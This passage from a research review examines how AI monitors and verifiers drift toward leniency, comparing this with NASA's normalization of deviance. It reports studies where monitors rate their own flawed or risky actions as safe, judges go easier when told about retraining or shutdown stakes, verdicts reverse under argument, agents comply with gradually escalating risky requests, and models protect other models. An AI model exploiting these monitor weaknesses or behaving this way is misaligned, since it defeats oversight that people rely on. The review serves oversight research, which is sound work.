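If Temkit's formula is right, this result agrees with Temkit's, because histories full of "no" made judges more lenient in that study too. The researchers instead treat it as contradicting Temkit's finding that judges follow the majority verdict.

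The results from the other two models are inconclusive. In 37 of Qwen3.6-27B's 50 exchanges about faulty solutions, the repair still ended by asserting that the solution was correct, so those exchanges lacked the clear correction the test required. The difference for this model was null. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B became more lenient by 3.8 points with the main wording, but the difference didn't hold up with the other four wordings. The faulty solutions also came from different problems, which may have been harder, so the histories differed in more than the verdict.

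A contrast effect would explain Ministral's behavior, since the content of the repair had no detectable effect on that model, but it wouldn't fully explain the results for the two Qwen models, where the content mattered. Mazaheri and Mazaheri don't propose a single mechanism.

Normalization of deviance is a poor explanation for Ministral's shift. Its standard moved toward acceptance, but past acceptance can't be the cause if the exchanges that ended in acceptance had no measurable effect. Each context held only one exchange, so the experiment can't show whether the shift would grow after ten or fifty. The exchange also gave no information about whether an earlier approval had turned out to be harmless.

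### When leniency is a correction

NASA's engineers started from a sound standard, that hot gas should not touch the O-rings, and moved further from it each time they relaxed it. Ministral's starting standard was so poor that it flagged about seven in ten correct solutions, so accepting more could be an improvement.

One of the researchers checked 50 of Ministral's false alarms by hand, all from runs with no earlier exchange. The flag was wrong in 41 of them (82 percent). Eight were defensible on a stricter reading, for example because a step was incomplete, and one seemed to come from a mistake in the benchmark's label. In one of the 41, Ministral wrote that multiplying 5 trees by 6 lemons a year by 10 years to get 300 was correct, but flagged the step because of how it handled the units.

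The flags that disappeared after an audit and repair were mostly of worthless types. Arithmetic and algebraic flags made up 97 percent of the reduction, and a hand check of 21 flags of those types found none defensible. The evidence is thin because one person checked one model at one wording, and with a sample of 21, the true share of defensible flags could be as high as 16 percent.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of correct solutions accepted, rose in all 15 combinations, and the rise remained significant after correction in six. But balanced accuracy gives equal weight to a percentage point of detection and a percentage point of false alarms, and the two are rarely equally important for a working overseer.

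Suppose Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reviewed 10,000 actions by an agent, 10 of which were violations, and had the same error rates as on the mathematical solutions:

| | No earlier exchange | After an audit and repair | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 9,990 × 0.232 ≈ 2,318 | 9,990 × 0.197 ≈ 1,968 | 350 fewer |
| Violations detected | 10 × 0.901 = 9.01 | 10 × 0.885 = 8.85 | 0.16 fewer |

The leniency prevents about 2,185 false alarms for each additional violation it misses. If each false alarm takes an engineer one minute, that is about 36 hours of work. Most companies would accept that trade if the missed violation were a deleted build folder, but not if it were a leaked customer database. In the experiment, where half of the solutions were faulty, the same change in rates prevents only about 2.2 false alarms per extra miss. Leniency looks better when violations are rare because nearly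 every flag is then a false alarm. For the same reason, Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms are the limiting factor for systems that detect computer break-ins.

An operator could easily misread the gain. In this example, the share of flags that are real violations rises from one in 258 to one in 223. In the standard model, that share rises whenever the criterion does, so a team that examines only flagged items would see an improvement even if the overseer had become dangerously lenient.

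Whether the shift is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed violation is than a false alarm. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) gives a formula for the best criterion. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, β is about 1 and the best criterion is about 0, so Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was too strict at −0.28 before the exchange and closer to the best criterion at −0.17 after it. If a miss is 5,000 times as bad, the best criterion is about −0.8, so the model was already too lenient before the exchange and became more so.

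Even where the shift helps, the verifier has learned nothing that justifies it. An audit of an unrelated mathematics problem contains no information about how often an agent breaks its rules or how much damage that does. The verifier's criterion moved closer to the right place by luck, and the same shift would harm a verifier that started out accepting too much.

*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes verifiers' tendency to accept flawed solutions, which earlier studies found when models checked their own work or that of stronger models. It also shows, partly on ProcessBench, that directly adjusting verifiers' internal activity can make them stricter or more lenient. When every solution got the same adjustment, verifiers either caught more errors but rejected more correct work, or caught fewer errors but rejected less correct work.

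Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence on starting point in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* when they changed the criterion models used to decide whether an action was warranted. Pushing the models toward acting made those that had been too reluctant to act more accurate, and those that had been too ready to act less accurate.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri's own results with reasoning turned on support this too. In the main experiment, the models answered without working through the solution first. When the two Qwen models could reason, their false-alarm rates with no earlier exchange fell from 18.5 to 6.3 percent and from 23.2 to 5.9 percent. An audit and repair still lowered false alarms relative to the filler, by 1.3 and 1.1 points. In proportion to each model's starting rate, the effect was about as large as before:

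| Model | Relative fall without reasoning | Relative fall with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 21.6% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 14.3% | 17.5% |

The criterion rose by 0.09 and 0.06, while d′ barely changed. The leniency therefore persisted after most of the false alarms that had made it useful were gone, and balanced accuracy no longer improved measurably. This part of the experiment used only one wording and about 18 times as many output tokens, and the researchers discarded a few answers that ran too long.

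### How far the result extends

All the evidence comes from one mathematics benchmark, from which Zheng and colleagues discarded solutions that experts couldn't agree on. Such cases are the most relevant to normalization of deviance, because NASA loosened its standard on damage whose seriousness was in dispute. A verifier might shift further on borderline items, as Temkit's judges did on items they were unsure about.

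Repeating the experiment on a permission reviewer would be harder. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, discuss people who watch for rare signals over long periods and detect fewer of them as time passes. If observers raise almost no false alarms at the start, their false-alarm rate can barely fall, and researchers can't tell whether the observers have raised their criterion for reporting a signal or become worse at distinguishing signals from noise. Mazaheri and Mazaheri's verifiers initially raised many false alarms, so a decrease was possible to detect. Claude Code's classifier blocked only 0.4 percent of acceptable actions in Anthropic's test, so an experimenter would need many thousands of acceptable actions to see the rate fall.

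The verifiers were also all open-weight models with at most 35 billion parameters, and frontier models may respond less. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five overseers restaurant recommendations to check against a user's requirements, along with accounts of how another model had supposedly verified each one. The longer accounts made overseers stricter. The most susceptible model's rate of rejecting correct recommendations rose from 58 to 96 percent, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 hardly changed. The accounts described the item under review, not an earlier one, so the study doesn't show how either Claude model would respond to a finished repair. It does show that text about past checking can make an overseer either stricter or more lenient.

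Mazaheri and Mazaheri chose their three models from five candidates. They first measured whether each model's false-alarm rate changed in response to explicit instructions to be lenient or strict, or to a plain restatement of the task. Two Gemma 4 models responded to none of these, and the researchers excluded them from the main analysis but published their results. An audit and repair had no measurable effect on Gemma-4-26B and raised the false-alarm rate of Gemma-4-31B by 1.6 points. The same history could therefore have the opposite effect if a company swapped one verifier for another.

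## Monitors that judge their own work, and judges told what their verdict will cause

The verifiers in Mazaheri and Mazaheri's experiment checked solutions from a benchmark. Coding agents often check their own work instead. A model changes a program, and the developer then asks it, in the same conversation, whether the change is safe. Similarly, the NASA engineers who assessed new O-ring damage had approved the earlier flights. They also worked under pressure to keep the shuttle flying. Researchers have looked for counterparts of both influences in language models.

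### The same action in the model's own turn

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compares how language models rate the same action in three formats. In the baseline, a user presented the action in a new conversation and asked the model to rate it. In the "previous turn" format, the action appeared in the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply. Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct in the last two formats than in the baseline.

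Two distinctions matter for the results. Attribution is explicit when the prompt states who produced the action, as in "you wrote this", and implicit when only the layout of the conversation suggests it. A test is on-policy when the model rates an action it generated itself, and off-policy when it rates a fixed example from another model or a person, even if the experimenter pasted that example into the model's turn.

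The researchers tested 10 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The models rated the correctness of code patches, the security risk of flawed patches, and the risk of actions such as forwarding confidential documents. For correctness, the researchers ran each project's own tests to find out which patches worked. They could then calculate AUROC, here the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen broken one:

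| Monitor rating GPT-5's patches | New conversation | Previous turn | Same turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (on-policy) | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (off-policy) | Not reported separately | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Under the standard model of signal detection theory, GPT-5's discrimination (d′) fell from about 3.3 to 2.0 and 1.7. A more lenient cutoff alone would not cause this drop, because AUROC doesn't depend on the cutoff. Ratings of broken patches rose more than ratings of working ones, which narrowed the gap between them. The rating scale may account for some of this, since a rating already close to 10 has little room to rise.

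In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve a patch with a security flaw when the patch was its own earlier output. Every patch in that test was flawed, so we can't tell from this result whether the monitor became more lenient or worse at telling flawed patches from sound ones. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated disclosing a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the disclosure was its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

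### Authorship and reasoning

Stating who wrote a patch made little difference to its rating. Khullar and colleagues presented flawed patches in a new conversation and attributed them to the monitor itself, to another model or to nobody. Each monitor's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the 10-point scale across these attributions.

An earlier experiment seems to contradict this. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked the model Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a city, gave it advice from a fictitious second model, and let it answer again. It changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5 percent when the researchers replaced it with "xx". When they told it that the visible answer came from another model, the difference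 disappeared (33.2 percent visible, 31.3 percent hidden).

The two findings are compatible if a label can remove the bias but not create it. In Khullar and colleagues' labeled prompts, the patch appeared in the user's turn of a new conversation, where there was no bias for the words "another model" to remove. The words "you wrote this" were evidently not enough to create one.

Simple copying doesn't explain why Gemma kept its answers. In a test that asked which of two numbers was even, Gemma changed its own visible answer only 8.8 percent of the time. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced its answer with the wrong number, Gemma changed it 74.5 percent of the time.

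Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the harmfulness of code and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) found that more reasoning did reduce the same model's tendency to favor itself, but on a task where it chose among options, one of which was connected to it. The tendency fell because the model noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option. An approval system could use such a refusal only if it could send the decision to someone else.

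### Why tests on fixed examples look too good

Developers usually test a monitor on a fixed set of examples, because they can label the set once and reuse it. Such a test is off-policy, so it misses most of the bias, which appears mainly when a monitor judges its own output. A developer could learn almost nothing about how well GPT-5 monitors itself from Claude Sonnet 4's score of 0.99 on GPT-5's patches.

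Suppose a developer measures an AUROC of 0.99 on fixed examples and chooses a cutoff that flags 95 percent of broken patches and 5 percent of working ones. In use, the monitor rates patches in the same turn it writes them, and its AUROC falls to 0.89. If only the ratings of broken patches have risen, and the standard model holds, the same cutoff now catches about 54 percent of them. False alarms stay at 5 percent, so they would not alert the developer to the problem.

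Off-policy tests sometimes detect the bias. Khullar and colleagues found clear shifts on 200 fixed computer-use scenarios that the monitors had not generated, half of them phishing or scam emails. Their results for fixed essays are harder to interpret, because the caption to their ranking of models implies that seven of the ten became harsher on essays presented as their own, while they describe more shifts toward leniency in the text.

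The remedy is to copy the action into a new conversation and ask for the rating there. This takes more compute, because a follow-up question can reuse the processing the model has already done. Claude Code's classifier and Codex's Auto-review both judge actions in a prompt separate from the agent's conversation, so neither uses the format that produced the bias. But Auto-review keeps its own past verdicts in its session. Khullar and colleagues tested ratings of past actions, not how past verdicts affect new ones, and they did not test long sessions.

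### Persisting with a failing choice

People often put more into a failing project when they chose it themselves, a tendency psychologists call escalation of commitment. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, repeated a classic experiment on this with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model invested $10 million in one of two company divisions, learned how that division had performed, and then split another $20 million between the two. In other trials, a predecessor had made the first investment.

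When the first choice had gone badly, o4-mini gave that division an average of $4.65 million if it had made the choice itself and $5.18 million if its predecessor had. People give more when the choice was their own. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) likewise found no sunk-cost effect in the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B under any condition, whereas people are clearly more willing to continue a project after spending money on it.

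So models can be biased toward their own work without becoming attached to failing investments. One possible reason is that the investment tasks give the model new evidence that its choice was bad, while a monitor rating its own patch has only the patch. Another is that o4-mini's training data probably included descriptions of the original experiment. Recognizing an experiment can greatly change a model's behavior. In Bose, gpt-oss-120B never went along with a group's obviously wrong answer in a standard conformity test, but did so 83.3 percent of the time when the prompt named the experiment.

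In other tasks, models do favor what they have already chosen or written. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* covers 19 models and reports evaluations that support their initial choices. Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) reports that psychologists found GPT-4o's stated opinion of Vladimir Putin shifted toward the view in the essay it had just written, whether positive or negative.

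O4-mini did escalate under pressure. Barkett, Long and Kröger assigned it the role of a finance executive who had championed a declining division for over two decades and now faced job insecurity, a divorce and a child's college fees. The model put an average of 68.95 percent of a $50 million budget into that division. These pressures seem similar to the production pressure in Vaughan's account, but the executive also held stock options tied to the division, so the investment may have been selfish rather than mistaken. The researchers did not test a version of the scenario without the pressures, and a model that convincingly plays a troubled executive may not act the same way as a monitor.

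When two instances of o4-mini deliberated, they escalated in 99.2 percent of trials if they decided as equals and in 46.2 percent if one only advised the other. Adding a second reviewer and asking the two to agree may therefore not make them more willing to abandon a bad decision.

### Judges told that a low score has consequences

A more direct test of pressure is to tell a judge what its verdict will cause. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,520 responses to questions from three benchmarks. The responses were either safe, subtly harmful or misleading, overtly harmful, or refusals. Three open-weight judges labeled each one "safe" or "unsafe" under four system prompts, for a total of 18,240 judgments.

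The neutral prompt contained only "You are a helpful AI assistant." Each of the others added a message saying that the judged model would be retrained if its scores were consistently low, that it would be permanently removed from use if they were consistently low, or that it would be released to millions of users if they were high. The researchers expected the first two messages to make judges more lenient and the third to make them stricter.

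All three made the judges slightly more lenient on average. The researchers report that the share of responses labeled unsafe fell by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the judge and the message. They describe these figures as averages over two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, but their detailed results for those benchmarks give smaller ones:

| Judge | Low scores lead to retraining | Low scores lead to shutdown | High scores lead to release |
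|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | −1.3 points | −1.2 points | −0.9 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −2.6 points | −1.7 points | −0.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −2.6 points | −1.1 points | −2.4 points |

Most of the effect comes from HarmBench, where the average fall was 2.7 points, compared with 0.5 on WildGuard. The largest change the researchers highlight is also from HarmBench, where DeepSeek-R1-32B labeled 33.1 percent of the subtly harmful responses unsafe under the neutral prompt and 23.3 percent under the release message, a fall of 9.8 points. The threat of shutdown lowered the same figure by 2.3 points.

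On HarmBench, the judges mainly became more lenient. Averaged over judges and messages, they flagged 30.9 percent of subtly harmful responses, down from 36.8 percent, and 9.1 percent of safe responses, down from 11.1 percent. If we count these as detections and false alarms, the criterion for flagging a response rose from about 0.78 to 0.92, while d′, which measures how well the judges distinguished harmful responses from safe ones, fell only from 0.88 to 0.83.

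Whether the stakes caused the shift is much less clear. The neutral prompt had no extra text of similar length, so any message that began with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" might have had the same effect. Mazaheri and Mazaheri used filler to rule out this kind of explanation. The promise of release moved judges in the same direction as the threats, and the threat of shutdown moved them less than the threat of retraining. Both results are hard to explain if judges were trying to spare a model from a bad outcome. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training has given models a general tendency to avoid conflict when an evaluation seems important. A prompt announcing an important evaluation with no consequences for the model would help test this.

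The researchers also ran a keyword search for mentions of the stakes in DeepSeek-R1-32B's written reasoning and found none in 4,560 judgments. Similarly, *The Silent Judge* found that judges' explanations left out the labels that had swayed them. But a keyword search misses paraphrases, and this one covered only one judge. The keywords also included everyday terms such as "consequence" and "production". It would be surprising if thousands of discussions of harmful text contained none of these, so someone should check the search before relying on this result.

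People show similar leniency. *Where all the Children are Above Average*, a meta-analysis by Jawahar and Williams, combined 22 studies with a total sample of 57,775. Performance ratings were about a third of a standard deviation higher when organizations used them for decisions such as pay and promotion than when they used them for purposes such as research or feedback. Unlike a model grading text, human raters may have to work with the people they mark down.

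Newer models may respond to stakes differently from these three judges. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that several more recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, acted to protect another model. But a comparison with NASA would require pressure that concerns the work itself. An experimenter could tell a monitor that blocking an action will delay a release, then compare its verdicts with the ones it gives after an equally long message about something unimportant.

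### Verdicts that change after an objection

An AI judge that favors its own earlier answers will still often reverse a verdict when given an argument for the other answer. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini choose the better of two answers for 100 prompts. The judges changed none of their 200 verdicts when asked neutrally to reconsider. When a follow-up message argued for the answer they had rejected, they reversed 49 percent of the time. When the researchers chose which answer to argue for without regard to the first verdict, 19.4 percent of verdicts changed, but they did not shift overall toward the answer the message favored.

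Kumaran and colleagues found both tendencies in Gemma. When the model could see its first answer, it kept that answer whenever the advice was neutral or agreed with it. When the first answer was hidden and the advice disagreed, the model's confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as the stated reliability of the advice justified. These models therefore seem to stick to their answers until someone objects, whereas Thiokol's engineers kept objecting on the night before the launch and did not change the decision.

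An objection to a permission reviewer's decision would most likely come from the agent whose action it just refused. Anthropic removes the agent's prose from the input to Claude Code's classifier, so the agent can't argue with it that way. Codex's reviewer does receive the agent's visible updates, so its operators have more reason to test whether it reverses refusals when the agent argues.

### How the biases compare with normalization of deviance

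These effects don't depend on a record of accepted anomalies:

| Effect | Same item, different verdict | Toward acceptance | Caused by past acceptance without harm | Builds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating one's own action | Yes | Mostly | No, by apparent authorship | Not tested |
| Message about consequences | Yes | Slightly, on average | No, by the added text | Not tested |
| Objection after a verdict | Yes | In either direction | No, by the objection | No steady increase over three objections |

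Even the condition on change is met only loosely, because the first two effects are differences between two prompts rather than between two points in time. A monitor that always rates its own work in the same conversation is lenient from its first verdict.

There is little evidence on accumulation. Dutta and Moharir put three objections to the judges one after another, and 10.2 percent of verdicts differed from the original after the first, 39.0 percent after the second and 18.6 percent after the third. The objections used different kinds of argument, so the rise and fall may reflect their content rather than their number. All three also disputed the same verdict, whereas NASA's decisions concerned a series of flights.

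Self-attribution bias could still contribute to a drift if it grew as a model took more actions. An experimenter could have an agent carry out 50 actions of similar risk and rate the first, tenth and fiftieth as it went, then have the same model rate those three again in new conversations. If the gap between the two sets of ratings stayed the same, the agent would have a fixed bias toward its own work, while a widening gap would show that its standard was loosening. The experimenter could then repeat the test with some earlier actions visibly causing harm, to see whether the lack of harm had contributed to the loosening.

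## Violations that are rare or that grow by small steps

NASA loosened its limits on O-ring damage a little at a time, and 24 shuttle flights returned safely before *Challenger*'s last. Similarly, a coding agent's requests may become riskier by small steps, and an AI overseer may judge hundreds of them without seeing a violation. Psychologists have studied how each of these conditions affects people, and AI researchers have run partly similar experiments on language models.

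### Estimates that rise by 40 cents

In an experiment on gradual misconduct, Gino and Bazerman showed people photographs of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of how much money the jar held (*When misconduct goes unnoticed*, 2009). Participants could reject each estimate or approve it by signing a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 percent of the true amount.

The jar always held about $10. For one group of 38 people, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and jumped to about $14 in the eleventh. For another 38, they rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the same round. From then on both groups judged identical estimates:

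| Round | Approved after a gradual rise | Approved after a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 26% | 3% |
| 12 | 61% | 24% |
| 16 | 61% | 37% |
| Average of rounds 11–16 | 52% | 24% |

Approvers earned 4 percent of each estimate they approved, but a computer checked one decision in ten and fined them $5 if they had approved a badly wrong estimate. Approving a $14 estimate therefore earned them 56 cents and led to an average fine of 50 cents. Both groups had this same small incentive to approve, so it can't explain the gap between them.

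In a second experiment with 74 people, approval in rounds 11 and 12 averaged 43 percent after a gradual rise and 12 percent after a jump. Participants then estimated the contents of the jar and were paid for accuracy. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the jump group's averaged $10.23. If these answers were honest, the gradual group had partly come to believe that the jar held more, though their estimates were still well below the $14 they had been approving.

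The design is close to the comparison needed to test for normalization of deviance, in which people judge the same item after equally long but different histories. But the gradual group had seen nine inflated estimates before round 11 and the other group had seen none, so the difference could be due to the amount of exposure rather than the small steps. A third group that saw the same nine estimates in random order would have separated these explanations. Participants also got no feedback until the end, so they could not learn along the way that an approval had done no harm.

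### Doubts about the data

The results are now in serious doubt. According to *The Fraudulent Science of Success*, an article in *The Atlantic*, an internal Harvard investigation concluded that Gino "committed research misconduct intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" in four papers. Gino has denied wrongdoing. The evidence became public through Data Colada, a blog by researchers who check published data. According to its post *Clusterfake*, none of Gino's co-authors had, to the bloggers' knowledge, helped collect the data for the studies in question.

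The penny-jar paper was not one of the four, but nobody other than Gino can vouch for its data. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators record the origin of their joint data, Bazerman reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's experiments. Bazerman never had the raw data and doesn't have what he would need to reproduce the results. In February 2025 he added that he had taken part in a direct replication of one representative experiment, which did not confirm the original result, and that he no longer stands by the paper's claims.

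The *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* page of FORRT's replication atlas lists one attempt to repeat the paper's findings and records it as a failure. The atlas's *Studies published in the 2020s* page includes Fong and colleagues' 2025 replication of the first experiment, which may be the project Bazerman joined.

The paper also contains a small statistical error. For the second experiment, Gino and Bazerman report a chi-squared value of 24.10 from 200 observations, but 74 people making two decisions each produce only 148. Treating 43 and 12 percent as counts out of 100 decisions per group gives exactly 24.10. With about 148 decisions, the value would be roughly 18, which would still be significant if the decisions were independent. The mistake isn't evidence of fabrication, but it is another reason to want the raw data.

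Research on people's own cheating offers some separate support for a gradual effect. *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* (Reeck and Ariely, 2025) reports that people slide into continuous cheating more easily when the change is gradual. However, someone who cheats has a personal gain to justify, and a reviewer of other people's work may not. Vaughan's documents on NASA remain better evidence about reviewers than the penny jar experiment.

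### Risky requests to an agent

The closest AI study of gradual change, *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026), tests models that act rather than models that judge. In each of its 157 scenarios, a simulated employee sends an AI agent a series of requests about files in an office workspace. The early requests are ordinary edits. A later one asks for a change that would make a file unsafe, for example by weakening an approval rule. The agent fails only if it makes the change, regardless of what it writes about it.

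Across nine models, the agents failed in 44.4 percent of 1,403 scored cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest failure rate, at 20.5 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest, at 92.9 percent. In scenarios about losing control of an AI system, the average failure rate was 93.3 percent. The rate also depended on the software around the model. With a version of Codex's tools, GPT-5.3's rate fell to 3.8 percent, but it also carried out fewer harmless requests.

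These rates would support a gradual effect only if the same risky request succeeded less often without the build-up, because the build-up can't explain the compliance of an agent that would have obeyed in its first turn. The benchmark's main controls are harmless scenarios, which the models refused in only 5 of 1,020 cases. These controls show that the models weren't refusing everything, but not how they would have answered the risky request at the start. Bisconti and colleagues place risky requests at controlled positions in the sequence, so comparing early and late positions could partly answer that question, but their headline figures don't include this comparison.

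It is also unclear how gradual the scenarios are. The researchers say they planned them with escalating risk, but a run of harmless edits followed by one dangerous request is closer to the sudden jump in Gino and Bazerman's work. Anthropic's test of Claude Code's classifier had the same structure.

An agent and an overseer could also respond differently to the same sequence of requests. Because the agent's task is to do what the user asks, a long cooperative exchange may make refusal seem out of place. An overseer has to judge the request, and it may not have cooperated with anyone. An experimenter could test an overseer by giving it the recorded scenarios and asking for a verdict on each change, then asking for the last verdict again with the earlier requests removed.

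### A hundred harmful answers in the context

A more extreme history is one in which nearly everything the model appears to have done was wrong. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, placed 100 medical questions and answers in the context of Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model. The answers appeared to be the model's own, and in different runs 0, 75, 90 or 100 percent of them gave subtly harmful advice. The model then answered new medical questions and questions about its conduct, such as whether it would take more resources than a task needed.

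Its answers did not become worse. After 100 harmful examples, the share of acceptable answers on taking resources was within one percentage point of the share after 100 correct examples. Kaplan's statistical test puts any change in that share at no more than 2.5 points in either direction. The model did, however, fail to answer more often, because it kept reasoning until it ran out of tokens:

| Harmful share of the 100 examples | Harmful answers to new medical questions | Medical questions unanswered (of 240) | Other questions unanswered (of 790) |
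|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 of 240 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0 of 219 | 21 | 26 |
| 90% | 0 of 204 | 36 | 31 |
| 100% | 0 of 194 | 46 | 55 |

The examples mainly affected how long the model deliberated. The missing answers in the 46 medical cases weaken the result a little, since nobody can tell what the model would have written. A permission reviewer that stalled this way would be safe only if the system treated a missing verdict as a refusal.

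Kaplan ran this test only with reasoning switched on, which limits what it shows about overseers. In the same study, harmful training changed the model's answers, but most of the change appeared only when Kaplan switched reasoning off. A harmful context might likewise change the answers of a model that responds without reasoning first, as the first stage of Claude Code's classifier does. In the runs with 75 and 90 percent harmful examples, the correct examples came last, closest to the new question, which could have weakened the effect of the harmful ones.

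The model may also have recognized the setup as artificial. Its reasoning mentioned being tested on 75 percent of the questions that followed harmful examples, compared with 39 percent after correct examples and 11 to 15 percent with no examples. A reviewer is less likely to notice anything odd about a real session in which each request is slightly riskier than the last. Like *Boiling the Frog*, the experiment tested how a model behaves, not how it judges another model's behavior. It is good evidence against the idea that a model simply copies whatever fills its context, but weaker evidence about an overseer's standard.

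### People and rare violations

Experiments on rarity seem to give two opposite results. Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, showed people a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. When the researchers reduced the share of blue dots from 50 to 6 percent, people began to call dots blue they had earlier called purple. Similarly, as threatening faces became rarer, people started to see milder ones as threatening. When unethical proposals became rarer, people reviewing research proposals rejected ones they would have accepted before. Warning people about the effect, or paying them to stay consistent, did not get rid of it.

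In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. Participants looked for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one picture in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. After later experiments, researchers attributed much of it to people requiring stronger evidence before reporting a target, rather than to a poorer ability to tell targets from other objects, which makes it a form of leniency.

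The results differ partly because the tasks require different kinds of judgment. A picture either contains a tool or doesn't, and a searcher who expects to find nothing can stop looking early. But no fixed line separates a threatening face from a neutral one, so people compare each face with others they have seen recently. When the most threatening faces disappear, moderately hostile ones seem more threatening by comparison.

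The effect of rarity also depends on feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions*, found that as targets grew rarer, people who learned after each answer whether they were right tended to become more lenient, while people who got no feedback tended to flag more. People who get feedback can learn that "no" is nearly always correct, whereas people without it have only the items to go by and may keep looking for about as many targets as before.

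If AI overseers resembled people in this respect, Claude Code's classifier, which never reads the results of commands, would tend to become stricter when violations are rare, while Codex's reviewer, which does read them, could become more lenient. Those results are poor feedback, however, because they show that a command ran but not whether approving it was right, and they can't show what would have happened if a denied command had run.

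Neither human effect is normalization of deviance. The luggage searchers didn't accept any known anomalies; they became more lenient because tools appeared less often. Their shift may have been reasonable. If their ability to discriminate (d′) stayed the same, a rise in misses from 7 to 30 percent means that their criterion rose by about 0.95. When prevalence falls from 50 to 1 percent, the optimal criterion rises by ln(99) ÷ d′, or about 1.5 if d′ is 3. The relative weight of misses and false alarms cancels out of this difference, so at that d′ the searchers raised their criterion by less than the optimal amount. An operator who wants the same detection rate at every prevalence would still consider the shift a failure.

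### Rare harmful sentences in one prompt

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested language models on text with different shares of violations. They built prompts of 600 to 6,000 tokens from numbered sentences taken from online posts and comments, and asked a model to list the numbers of the harmful ones. Harmful sentences made up 5, 10, 25 or 50 percent of a prompt. They tested three small open-weight models on three kinds of harm (toxic comments, offensive language and hate speech), and repeated each setting 128 times with different sentences.

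They report recall, which is the same as the detection rate, and precision, the share of flagged sentences that really are harmful. Precision depends heavily on how common violations are, even when the overseer's standard doesn't move. Their results for toxic comments judged one at a time show this. The false-alarm rates below follow from their published figures:

| Model | Share of comments that are toxic | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
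|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.8% | 98.4% | 30.1% | 28.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 50% | 98.0% | 30.4% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.8% | 94.5% | 12.7% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 93.1% | 13.0% | 87.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.8% | 97.5% | 29.7% | 28.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 96.9% | 30.2% | 76.5% |

The models saw each comment in a separate prompt, so they couldn't tell how common toxic comments were. When toxic comments were more common, the models' two error rates hardly changed, but precision was 40 to 48 percentage points higher. A company that tracked only precision might conclude that its overseer was getting worse when violations had merely become rarer.

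Recall has no such built-in dependence, so it is the better measure of what happens in the long prompts. Llama-3's recall rose with the share of harmful sentences at every prompt length, and precision rose too. The model therefore missed a larger share of the harmful sentences when they were rare, as human searchers do. In Ghorbanpour and Fraser's summary of all three models, performance instead peaks when a quarter of the sentences are harmful and falls at both extremes. Both accounts show worse performance when harmful sentences are rare, as they are for most real overseers.

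When Llama-3 judged many sentences together, the share it flagged was also closer to the true share than when it judged them one at a time. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a prompt with many sentences helps a model estimate how many are harmful but doesn't give it enough evidence to tell which ones. If so, the model adjusts its criterion to the other sentences in the prompt. But they did not calculate d′, and harmful sentences may be harder to find among many harmless ones. Recall also fell as prompts grew longer, and models generally found harmful sentences most reliably at the beginning of the prompt.

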